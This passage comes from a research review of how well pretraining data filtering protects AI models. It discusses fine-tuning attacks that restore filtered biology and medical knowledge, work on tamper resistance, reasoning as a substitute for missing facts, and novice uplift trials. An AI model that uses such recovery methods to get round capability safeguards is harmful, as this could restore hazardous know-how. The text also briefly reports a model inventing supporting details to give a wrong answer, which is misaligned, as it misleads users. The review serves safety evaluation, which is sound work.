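The two filter-only results, 0.10 million tokens and over 305 million, differ by a factor of more than 3,000, but they don't contradict each other. Differences in model size and length of pretraining explain part of the gap. When each result is expressed as a share of the model's pretraining tokens, the two differ by a factor of about 110.

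Much of the rest probably comes from how recovery is measured. A model can lower its loss on medical papers by getting better at predicting any of their words, including the stock phrases of journal articles. Glarou and Jaggi's twin had learned from web pages, so a little PubMed text could make the filtered model more familiar with journal style than the twin was, and let it match the twin's loss while knowing less medicine. Answering WMDP-Bio questions requires particular facts, which a model doesn't gain by learning the style of the papers. Glarou and Jaggi's own results show that the two measures can disagree. They continued the attacks on their larger models well past the point of equal PubMed loss, and the suppressed models still ended up doing worse on medical questions than the models that had only been filtered.

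The subjects also differ. Medicine is broad and overlaps with everyday writing, so a filter misses many fragments of it, while WMDP-Bio covers narrower material. The attacks were also tuned to different degrees. Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate and schedule that reached the twin's loss with the fewest tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report a single learning rate and think other attacks would probably work better, so some of the resistance they found may be due to under-elicitation.

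Token-level filtering also looks less effective when measured by fine-tuning than by the 7,000-fold slowdown. Rathi and Radford compared their filters with an unlearning method called RMU and counted the tokens needed to match the twin's loss on medical text. At 1.8 billion weights, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, and the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many. Recovery therefore took about nine times as many tokens after token-level filtering as after document-level filtering, although the two slowdowns in pretraining computation differ by a factor of more than 200. Glarou and Jaggi found a factor of only 2.2 between the two kinds of filter at 1.03 billion weights, with different filter settings.

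### Models of proteins and genomes

Maiwald and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with protein language models, which learn to predict hidden parts of protein sequences. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, some on a full protein database and others on versions without viral proteins.

Increasing model size helped the filtered models much less than the unfiltered ones on the withheld viral proteins. One test measured the rank correlation between predicted and laboratory-measured effects of mutations, where 1 is perfect agreement. From the smallest models to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the filtered ones. On other proteins, the two improved almost equally.

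Further training on the withheld proteins closed the gap at every model size. The largest model needed 12 to 20 hours on one H100, costing $47 to $79, to match its unfiltered twin at predicting hidden parts of sequences. These figures are ranges because the team tested the model only at intervals during fine-tuning. The two smallest models had already caught up by the first test, so only an upper bound on their cost is known. The dollar figures exclude the work of finding data. Maiwald and colleagues consider this reasonable because most of the relevant sequences are public.

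Studies differ on how the training needed for recovery changes with model size. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover on sequence prediction, while Rathi and Radford found that they needed a smaller share. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the number of tokens needed to undo the plain filter fell slightly, from 0.13 million at 113 million weights to 0.10 million at 1.03 billion. Processor time still rose about sevenfold because larger models use more computation per token, but it remained tiny. Rathi and Radford, like Maiwald and colleagues, found that filtering removes more of a larger model's ability, but this alone doesn't show that restoring it gets harder in proportion.

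*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson) describes a test by Princeton University, Scale AI and others on Evo 2, a genome model whose developers withheld some viruses from its training data. Within 50 fine-tuning steps, or less than an hour on one H100, the model predicted withheld material about as well as harmless sequences of a kind it had trained on. The researchers also found useful signals inside the model before any fine-tuning. They caution that its predictions are still too weak and unreliable for easy misuse, with a correlation of only about 0.2 on one task. They had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

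### An objection to the fine-tuning results

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a filtered model's slow recovery may have little to do with the missing data. Two sets of weights can give the same answer to every question and still respond differently to fine-tuning, so the speed of an attack depends partly on which set the developer released.

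Using little compute, they rewrote the weights of each of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models without changing its outputs. They then fine-tuned every version for 293 updates, three times with different random seeds. The table gives the median number of updates before a model first reached 60 percent on the training questions, and its average scores at the end.

| Model | Updates to reach 60% | Final score, training questions | Final score, unseen questions |
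|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The rewritten filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered model. A different rewriting made the unfiltered model slower than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had seen all the data.

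The team also proves that missing information can't by itself guarantee slow recovery. One proof uses a model with a single weight, a. The input x is either +1 or −1, the right answer is x, and the model outputs a × x. When a = 0, the output is always 0 and carries no information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and its slope at a = 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1 and makes every answer correct. The model recovers in one step because the input already contains all the information the task requires.

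Rosati and colleagues say their result limits what developers can certify but doesn't mean that filtering is useless. Elsewhere in the paper they go further and call the earlier findings on tamper resistance artifacts of how the weights are represented. The evidence for this stronger claim is weak. On unseen questions, rewriting the filtered model shrank its deficit from about 15 points to 6, and three runs are too few to show whether the remaining 6 points are real. The main comparison also uses a sped-up filtered model but leaves the unfiltered model in its released form. An attacker would use the fastest version of either, and the gap might reopen if the tester sped up both.

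The experiment also ran for only 293 updates, compared with 10,000 steps in the original attack. A model may catch up early on the easier questions and still lack facts that it would learn only through long training. The mathematical analysis of speed covers plain gradient descent, the simplest training method, and Rosati and colleagues note that other methods need their own analysis. Their results still weaken any claim that the early part of a recovery curve measures only missing knowledge.

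### From training costs to retries

The closest thing to a retry comparison is a test of computer programming. *Introducing talkie* describes language models trained only on text from before 1931, which predates modern computers. The researchers paired these models with others of the same design trained on the web, and gave both groups 100 attempts at each problem in a test of short Python programs. One problem was to write the inverse of a function that shifts every letter five places forward, and the old-text model solved it by changing a plus sign to a minus. The 13-billion-weight model and its web-trained counterpart also used the same amount of training computation, according to the project's model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*.

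The researchers plotted pass@100 against training computation, so the results show the gap between the two models at 100 attempts and how it changes with scale, but not how many attempts the old-text model would need to match one attempt by its twin. A 1931 cutoff also removes far more text than a hazard filter would.

Loss figures can't show how many more attempts a filtered model needs, because they don't show which words became harder to predict. Suppose filtering raises a model's average loss by 0.1 per token on a 100-token passage. The total rise is 10, so the whole passage becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times less probable. If the rise is spread evenly, a five-token answer within the passage becomes only e^0.5, or about 1.6, times less probable. If the entire rise falls on those five tokens, the answer becomes about 22,000 times less probable. For a model that answers from memory, the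 number of attempts needed grows in the same proportion, so the same rise in average loss could mean about 1.6 times as many attempts or about 22,000 times as many.

Roland and colleagues found that the rise tends to be concentrated in a few subject-specific tokens, which favours the higher end. But they imitated filtering by switching off part of a finished model, and a user who needs a fact may accept many wordings of it.

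Fine-tuning costs are more directly useful, because they limit how much protection a filter can give against someone who has the weights. Suppose a result costs $1 with the unfiltered twin and $10 with the filtered model because it needs more retries. If a $50 fine-tuning run closes the gap completely, the user recovers that cost after six results. If the user must also spend $20,000 on data, breaking even takes about 2,200 results, so someone who wants only a few would spend less by retrying. Someone who can reach the model only through the developer's service usually can't fine-tune it freely, so these costs don't limit the filter's protection against that user.

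## Can longer reasoning replace missing knowledge?

A filtered model can reason its way to a missing result only if the knowledge it still has, or something in the prompt, implies that result. For example, a model that never read the shortest route between two towns can work it out from a map and some arithmetic. A stranger's birthday doesn't follow from anything else, so a model that never read the date can only guess it, however long it reasons.

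*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) calls facts like the birthday arbitrary, meaning that a question has m equally likely candidate answers and the answers to other questions give no clue to this one. This is the best case for a filter, and few real facts fit the definition. The boiling points of similar chemicals often change in a regular way, so a model that knows several of them can estimate one that is missing. Some answers are also much more common than others, which helped the never-exposed model in the TOFU comparison answer so many questions about invented authors.

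### Why more computation adds no information

The argument uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing narrows down another. Picking out one of 1,024 equally likely candidates takes 10 bits, because halving the list ten times leaves a single candidate. If a model's training data rule out all but 16 candidates, the model has 6 of those 10 bits.

Let A be the right answer, P the trained model, T everything the model writes over any number of attempts, and R the final answer. A can affect P only through the training data, P produces T, and the user or a program works out R from T. Each step can lose information about A but can't add any, so

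I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; P)

where I(A; R) is the mutual information between A and R. This covers long reasoning, repeated attempts, voting and any other procedure that relies on the model alone. It holds for a model of any size.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng turn this into a limit on accuracy with a standard result called Fano's inequality. In bits, it is

chance of a right answer ≤ [I(A; P) + 1] / log2(m)

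The limit is quite loose. For 1,024 candidates and a model with no information, it allows 10 percent accuracy, although no method can beat blind guessing, which is right about 0.1 percent of the time. For a model with 6 bits of information, it allows 70 percent, but actual accuracy depends on how those bits are spread across questions. A model that has narrowed every question to 16 candidates has 6 bits and scores only about 6 percent. A model that knows 60 percent of the answers outright and nothing about the rest also has 6 bits on average, but it would score about 60 percent. The number of bits a filter removes therefore doesn't show how many attempts a user will need.

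### How far guessing goes

The theorem's limit applies to a single final answer that the user gets without outside help. A user who can test answers learns something from every test. With m equally likely candidates, k different guesses include the right one with probability k/m, so testing 500 of 1,000 candidates gives a 50% chance of finding it.

Independent attempts are less efficient because they repeat earlier guesses. Even if the model is equally likely to pick each candidate, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k, or 39 percent for the same 500 attempts. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer wastes even more attempts. The user can reduce the repetition by listing the failed guesses in the prompt.

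Guessing becomes much harder when a result has several unknown parts. Five settings with ten possible values each make 100,000 combinations, and finding the right one takes about 50,000 tests on average. But if the user can test each setting separately, 50 tests are always enough. The number of tests needed to replace the same missing text therefore depends on whether a partly right answer gives a visible sign of progress.

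### Longer reasoning on questions of fact

Zhao, Hooi and Ng also tested 14 reasoning models without search access on three sets of factual questions. SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric mostly ask for single facts, while many questions in FRAMES require the model to combine several. The researchers lengthened the reasoning by raising the model's effort setting or token budget. For some open-weight models, they added "Wait" each time the model was about to stop.

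For most models, longer reasoning didn't consistently improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but got about the same share of questions right. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but nothing more at 2,048. With the smallest budgets, they often ran out of tokens before finishing their reasoning.

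Wrong answers often became more common with longer reasoning, because the models attempted questions they had previously declined. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by over 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. When gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, reasoned for longer, 95 percent of its new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at low effort. One question asked when a computer scientist had become a fellow of an AI society. At low effort, the model declined to answer. At high effort, it made up supporting details and answered 2005, but the right answer was 1993. For a user who has to check every answer, this kind of longer reasoning means both more tokens and more failed checks.

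A little reasoning can still give much higher accuracy than none. The table compares accuracy with reasoning off or nearly off to accuracy at a low setting.

| Model | SimpleQA, off | SimpleQA, low | FRAMES, off | FRAMES, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 14.6% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 17.0% |

GPT-5 used only about 480 reasoning tokens per question on SimpleQA and 680 on FRAMES. Part of its gain on FRAMES came from answering more often, since without reasoning it declined 75 percent of the questions. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, gained nothing from reasoning on questions about single facts but doubled its score on questions that combine facts. Zhao, Hooi and Ng suggest that reasoning helps a model retrieve and combine facts it already holds, and that Qwen3-8B lacks many of the facts in SimpleQA. If they are right, a tester who switches off reasoning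 could miss knowledge that a filter left behind.

The team also took a majority vote over up to 15 attempts, and most models again gained little or nothing. Majority voting doesn't measure how often at least one attempt was right, which matters more to a user who can check answers.

With a search tool, more reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0 percent on 200 questions about hard-to-find facts. Without one, its accuracy stayed the same even when it used almost 20 times as many reasoning tokens. This fits the theorem, because a search tool supplies information from outside the model. But none of the 14 models had an unfiltered twin or a known gap in its training data, so a flat curve could mean either that a fact was missing or that the model had already retrieved everything it knew within the first few hundred tokens. The flat curves that McFadyen and colleagues found on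 HealthBench are ambiguous in the same way.

### Reinventing known algorithms

Algorithms are better suited to testing derivation, because a model can in principle work out an algorithm from the problem it solves. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 20 well-known algorithms, ranging from Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers to Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices. Training new models without these algorithms would have been too expensive, so the team used unlearning to suppress them in three open-weight models with 4 billion to 12 billion weights, making a separate copy of each model for each algorithm.

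They first fine-tuned each copy to answer questions about its algorithm as if it had never heard of the algorithm. Then they used reinforcement learning, with a second model rewarding readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. Afterwards, 90 to 96 percent of test answers showed no knowledge of it, depending on the model.

Each copy then had to write a program for a task that needed the missing algorithm. One task was to find the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others, with a limit on how fast the running time could grow with the size of the network. Dijkstra's algorithm meets that limit. A computer ran each program on a set of tests with a time limit. If the program failed, the same model reviewed it and wrote a diagnosis for the next round, up to 20 rounds. The researchers ran 128 trials per algorithm at each of three hint levels: no hint, a general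 hint about the approach, and a step-by-step description in words. They also read every program that passed and rejected some that had passed by luck.

The table gives the average share of successful trials over the 20 algorithms.

| Model | Original, no hint | Suppressed, no hint | Suppressed, general hint | Suppressed, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
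| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0% | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Without hints, the three models together recovered only 11 of the 20 algorithms. Difficulty explains much of the pattern. Among the 18 algorithms used in problems that a programming website rates for difficulty, the models recovered 11 of the 12 easiest but none of the six hardest. A general hint added only 5 to 9 points to the average. The step-by-step hint brought the models close to or above their original success rates, but it left them little to do except turn the description into code. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test required little beyond careful reading.

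The team ran the same tests on the original models, so the results also show how many times as many trials a suppressed model needs on single algorithms. The original Gemma model succeeded in 110 of 128 trials on Prim's algorithm, which finds the links with the lowest total weight that connect all the points in a network. The suppressed copy succeeded in four, so by the formula for a single task it needs about 62 times as many trials. For Gray codes, an ordering of binary numbers in which neighbours differ by one digit, the multiplier is only about 3. On KMP, a method for searching text, the original succeeded 89 percent of the time and the suppressed copy never did. Its 128 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 2.3 percent, so the multiplier is at least about 95. These calculations treat the eight versions of each problem as equally hard.

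On a few algorithms, the suppressed model did better than the original. Gemma's success rate on Dijkstra's algorithm rose from 52 to 88 percent after unlearning, so the procedure must have changed more than the model's knowledge. The team trained only one copy for each pair of model and algorithm, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

Feedback made successes more frequent but didn't extend them to new algorithms. Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in 20.5 percent of trials without reviews of its failed programs, in 30.1 percent when it reviewed them itself, and in 36.6 percent when a stronger model did. In each case, it recovered half of the algorithms. Without reviews, the model wrote less each round and sometimes stopped trying or attributed its failures to the testing program. Reviews kept it working for longer, but mostly on its initial approach. Over 128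 trials, the model recovered every algorithm it ever solved in the first round of at least one trial. For a small model like this, starting again seems a better way to reach a new result than prolonging a failed run. The researchers counted tokens per round rather than per success, so their results can be used to calculate multipliers for trials but not for tokens.

### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

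Zhao, Luo and colleagues treat the suppressed models' success rates as an approximate upper limit on how well these models could invent the algorithms, because unlearning may leave some knowledge behind. But unlearning can also make a model worse at deriving an algorithm than a model that never read about it. The reinforcement learning gave no reward to answers that correctly described the algorithm's central mechanism, even if the model had derived it afresh, so the training discouraged a step that the later test required.

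The team kept the programming tasks out of the unlearning data to prevent this, and points to the models' success with hints as evidence that they could still do the work. That evidence is only partly convincing, because a step-by-step hint already contains the mechanism, and success with one doesn't show that the model would have written it unprompted. Some copies also suffered wider damage. After Gemma unlearned the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, which is used in decompressing files, its score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 82 to 46 percent.

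The experiment was also easier than recovery from a real filter because the team suppressed only one algorithm at a time. The copy without Dijkstra's algorithm had presumably kept Prim's, which works in a very similar way. A filter that removed all writing on networks would leave the model much less related knowledge to use.

In a second experiment, the team left the models' weights, and so their knowledge, unchanged but blocked the tokens that begin the names of algorithms. Success rates fell by an average of 23 points across four models. Some of this drop came from general disruption, because the blocked tokens also occur in ordinary reasoning. But the drop still suggests that the models had often solved the tasks by recalling an algorithm's name and then the program that goes with it.

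This experiment also included two larger models, with 27 billion and 31 billion weights. With names blocked, the models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights never produced the Stoer–Wagner algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to cut a network in two. The larger models produced it in 31 and 69 percent of trials, and each recovered all 20 algorithms at least once. All of these models had been trained on the algorithms, so the larger ones may have recalled the algorithms rather than derived them. Still, the results show that a small model's failures don't reliably predict what a larger one can do when its usual way of recalling an answer is blocked.

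*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives another example of recall that looks like reasoning. A model with 20 billion weights had to decide which of two rival explanations reinterpreted an existing theory, in three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones. It was right in 87 percent of 60 trials with the real names in place, but its accuracy fell to 48 percent, about chance, when the names were replaced. It still recognised relativity every time, because the formula is recognisable whatever its symbols are called. Five episodes are too few to establish a general rule, but recall could also look like reasoning in a test of a filtered model if the model had learned a telling name or formula from a few stray documents.

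### Models trained only on old text

Training a model only on text from before a certain date resembles filtering more closely than unlearning does, because the model never reads the later text. Telling a modern model to ignore what it learned about later years can't replace such training because it doesn't reliably remove the knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

The talkie model, whose training text ends in 1930, performs about as well as its web-trained twin on language and arithmetic but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halves that gap. *Introducing talkie* suggests that errors in scanned text and differences in subject matter explain some of the rest. In a controlled test, models trained on old books transcribed by ordinary scanning software learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human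 transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. The knowledge gap therefore reflects bad scans as well as missing knowledge.

In the programming test, every correct program from the old-text models was either a simple one-line program or a small change to an example in the prompt. The models' success rate rose slowly with training computation. These results are weak evidence that the models can derive missing knowledge, since the prompt supplied most of each answer.

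Filtering by date also lets some later knowledge through, because some documents carry wrong dates and some old books have modern introductions. The 13-billion-weight talkie model can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with 2,344 dated events from 1700 to 2025. The models it tests are worse at predicting descriptions of events that happened after their cutoff dates, as expected if filtering works. Later training can also add modern knowledge, and talkie's developers used present-day Claude models to grade its answers and hold practice conversations with it.

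Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried to get a model to rediscover modern physics. His project, Machina Mirabilis, produced GPT-1900, a family of models trained on text from before 1900. Hla presented observations that had led to quantum theory and relativity, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on such attempts, notes that the model once proposed that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's explanation. Most of the time, it failed and produced phrases in the style of old physics books without connecting the observations.

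Pass@k would count that one good answer as a success, but a physicist in 1900 would have had no quick way to pick it out from the many failures. Hla, who knew the answer, also gave strong hints by choosing the observations and supplying a thought experiment that had helped Einstein. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes further training of one version to reason about observations that contradict 19th-century physics. If the rewards favoured modern explanations, this training would have supplied some of the missing knowledge. The standard version was also trained on some text from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the page for a stricter version with 3.29 billion weights.

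These models are so small, and their training text so poor, that their failures are weak evidence about what a leading model could derive. A leading model trained on text selected just as strictly would be a much better test, but there is probably not enough old text to train one. The talkie team estimates that it could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022.

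### An open problem in mathematics

In May 2026, a much stronger AI disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier, Zhang reports. Nobody had written down a disproof, so the AI must have derived it. According to Zhang, Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considers the result a real conceptual advance. He thinks the AI introduced some new, small-scale abstractions rather than relying on simple brute-force search.

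The limits that Zhao, Luo and colleagues found in small models are therefore not general limits on derivation. Recovering an algorithm that a model with 4 billion weights fails to recover in 128 trials is far easier than solving a problem that stayed open for 80 years. If a hazardous result follows from knowledge that a filter leaves in place, a strong enough model may well reach it, and the inference, time and retrying needed will probably fall as models improve.

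But the AI could draw on the mathematical literature, and Mullainathan notes that it combined ideas already in print. A fair comparison for a filter would be a model that had to solve a number theory problem without having read any number theory. It would first have to rebuild the intermediate results, and a cost multiplier would measure how much longer that takes. We can't calculate that figure from the Erdős result alone, because we would also need a filtered twin's attempts at the same problem.

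### From proofs to experiments

Mathematical proofs are well suited to long reasoning because the axioms already imply the theorem and a computer can check a formal proof with very little compute. By contrast, researchers had to measure many facts in chemistry and biology rather than deduce them, and checking a model's guess about such a fact requires laboratory work.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, takes the objection further, accepting that a language model could plausibly have derived the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but arguing that it could not have come up with the assumptions, because too few observations pointed to them. The Erdős result doesn't settle this, since mathematicians agree on the axioms in advance. However, a user who wants one particular laboratory fact seldom needs a new theory of nature. For that user, the information bound is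 a more serious obstacle than the one Zahavy describes.

For many laboratory facts, theory narrows the possibilities and experiments decide among those that remain. Suppose a procedure has 10,000 possible values for one setting, and a model that knows the relevant theory can reduce them to 50. Testing them one at a time would take about 5,000 experiments on average without the theory and about 25 with it. At $1,000 per experiment, the user would spend about $5 million without the theory and about $25,000 with it. A filter that removed the theory would therefore multiply the cost by about 200, and nearly all of the extra money would go to laboratory work.

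The multiplier shrinks if each experiment shows not only whether it succeeded but also whether the chosen value was too high or too low, because the user can then halve the range every time. In that case, 14 experiments are enough for 10,000 values and six are enough for 50, so the filter only a little more than doubles the number of experiments needed. Good measurements can therefore make up for missing theory. Calculation can also replace some experiments. For instance, chemists can compute many properties of small molecules from quantum mechanics, although the amount of computation grows quickly with the size of the molecule.

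A model can miss the underlying law even with plenty of data. Zhang describes a test from July 2026 in which Mullainathan and his colleagues gave an AI model of orbital mechanics several simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the systems but produced a different, faulty law of gravity for each one. The result may not carry over to large language models reasoning at length, because this model was specialised.

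*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes testing discovery in artificial worlds with hidden laws. No training text describes such a world, so a model can't recall the answer, and the tester decides how many experiments to allow and how much of the model's budget each one uses. The same method could measure how much more work a model has to do when it lacks knowledge. A tester could give one copy of a model a textbook on half of the world's laws, give another copy nothing, and count how many more experiments and tokens the second copy needs to find the other half.

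## How are the hours of experts and novices measured?

The user has to turn a goal into a task the model can work on, notice the model's errors, fill in the steps it leaves out, and decide which results to trust. The hours this takes depend on the user's expertise, because an expert may spot in a minute an error that delays a novice by a week.

Suppose that a user spends F hours framing a task and r hours on each of n attempts. The total is

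H = F + n × r

If an unfiltered model needs 10 attempts and a filtered one needs 100, the multiplier in attempts is 10. If a person spends 10 hours framing the problem and six minutes on each attempt, human time rises from 11 hours to 20. If each attempt instead takes an hour of attention, human time rises from 20 hours to 110. Converting a multiplier in attempts into one in human hours therefore requires timing people at work.

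Researchers have measured these hours in three ways. They give novices a task with or without a model, ask experts to get as far as they can in a fixed time, or time skilled people who work without a model. No published trial appears to have given people a filtered model, so the existing trials show how to measure the protection that filtering provides and roughly how large it could be.

### Trials with novices

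*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial, which the research group Active Site ran with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours. They worked alone on five harmless tasks that stand in for stages of a virology project, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

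Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) finished all three core tasks. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have raised the success rate a lot or lowered it. The team had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with models and 18.8 percent without. At the rates it saw, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

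The results on single tasks are a little more informative. On the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without them. Pooling all five tasks, the team estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

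These figures give a rough limit on how much a filter could have hindered such users. A novice can ignore an unhelpful model and search the web, so removing some of a model's knowledge should hinder a novice no more than removing the whole model. If full access makes success 1.42 times as likely, a filter can at most undo that gain, unless the filtered model misleads people with confident wrong answers. The limit applies to models from mid-2025, and today's models are much stronger.

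Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on work at a computer. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The team describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) with and without models. Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold.

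Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49 percent and novices with models scored 25 percent. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the people with models never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In a post on the lessons of that trial, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that such results reflect both what a model can do and how well people use it. A filter might therefore make little difference to novices who were already getting little out of the unfiltered model.

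### When most people never finish

A trial that measures hours needs a way to count people who run out of time. Suppose that 20 people use an unfiltered model and 20 use its filtered counterpart, each for up to 40 hours. In the unfiltered group, 12 people succeed, after 6, 8, 10, 12, 15, 18, 20, 24, 28, 30, 34 and 38 hours, and eight reach the limit. In the filtered group, six succeed, after 10, 16, 22, 28, 33 and 39 hours, two give up after 20 hours, and 12 reach the limit. The time recorded for anyone who stops without succeeding is a censored result.

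A completion curve, which statisticians call a Kaplan–Meier curve, shows the share of people who have succeeded by each hour. The calculation starts with everyone unfinished. At each success, it multiplies the unfinished share by

1 − (successes at that hour / people still working just before it)

After two successes in the filtered group, the unfinished share is 90 percent and 18 people are still working. Two of them then give up, so 16 are working when the third success comes at 22 hours, and the share falls to 0.90 × 15/16, or 84 percent. By 40 hours it is 67.5 percent, so by the curve's estimate 32.5 percent have finished. Counting the two who gave up as failures gives 6 out of 20, or 30 percent. The curve is based on the assumption that they would have done as well as those who stayed, which is too generous if they left because they were stuck.

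The table gives several summaries of the same invented trial.

| Measure | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Finished within 40 hours, from the curve | 60% | 32.5% |
| Average hours, finishers only | 20.3 | 24.7 |
| Median hours to success | 30 | over 40 |
| Average hours until success or the limit | 28.2 | 35.2 |
| Hours worked by the whole group per success | 47 | 111 |

The average for finishers is only about a fifth higher in the filtered group, but it understates the filter's effect because it leaves out the people whom the filter stopped. The fourth measure, the restricted mean, includes them but counts each one as 40 hours at most. The last row shows all the hours a group worked, including those of people who failed, divided by its number of successes. The unfiltered group had 12 successes in 563 hours and the filtered group had six in 668, so the unfiltered group's completion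 rate was 2.4 times as high. If the chance of success per hour is constant, this ratio is also the multiplier for the human hours needed to succeed.

The ratio's uncertainty depends mainly on the number of successes. With 12 successes in one group and 6 in the other, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is about √(1/12 + 1/6), or 0.5, which gives a 95 percent interval from 0.9 to 6.3. A study of forty people working more than 1,200 hours in total would therefore not establish whether the filter had no effect or made the task take six times as long.

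Cox regression, a more general method, allows the chance of success to change over time, but it still assumes that the ratio between the groups stays the same. That assumption may not hold for a filter. If some people in the filtered group already know the missing fact and succeed early while the rest never do, the ratio starts near 1 and then grows. The tester should therefore publish the curves as well as the ratio.

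Hong and colleagues used completion curves and restricted means. On the cell culture task, people with models took an average of 33.3 days within a 53-day window, compared with 39.3 days for people without them. The 6-day difference (interval 1 to 11 days) corresponds to roughly 16 hours of laboratory sessions. The median was 31 days with models and 45 without. These are calendar days, during which people also worked on other tasks, so they don't measure the hours spent on cell culture.

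For the three core tasks together, the restricted means were 52.0 days with models and 51.9 without, in a window of 53.0 days. So few people finished that the two figures could hardly have differed. By a standard formula, an 80 percent chance of detecting a twofold ratio of completion rates requires about 65 successes across two equal groups. The trial had nine, and at that rate of success it would have needed about 1,100 people to reach 65.

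### Timing experts

Experts finish more often, so a trial with them needs fewer people, though they are harder to recruit. In expert red-teaming, a tester asks specialists to obtain a forbidden or proxy result from a model and records how far they get in a set number of hours. The biology trials tend to score written plans instead of timing successes. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report published with that model, Anthropic gave some biologists with doctorates access to AI models and others only the internet. Those with models earned 64% of the available marks and those without earned 37%, and no plan was fully workable. In a 2024 red-team trial by the research organisation RAND, 36 experts, students and novices did about as well with models as without, although refusals by the public models may have hidden some of the benefit.

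Such scores give the vertical gap at a fixed amount of effort. Converting that gap into extra hours requires scores at several points in time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that measured the horizontal gap directly. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning program run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the stronger Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so people needed 1.8 times as many hours with the weaker model.

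This method is probably the best template for testing a filter, with the filtered model replacing the weaker one. Every participant can be scored at every hour by their program's running time, even if they miss a particular target. The test therefore needs far fewer people than a task on which most fail outright. The 1.8-fold figure does not measure the effect of filtering, because the two models differ in much more than their training data. The method also works only for tasks with a graded score, and a user who is missing a fact often has no partial result to grade.

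### Timing people without a model

Human baseline times are the hours that skilled people take to complete a task without AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR collects them for tasks in software, machine learning and computer security. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives slow outliers less weight than an ordinary average does. For times of 1, 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 2.5 hours and the ordinary average is 3.7.

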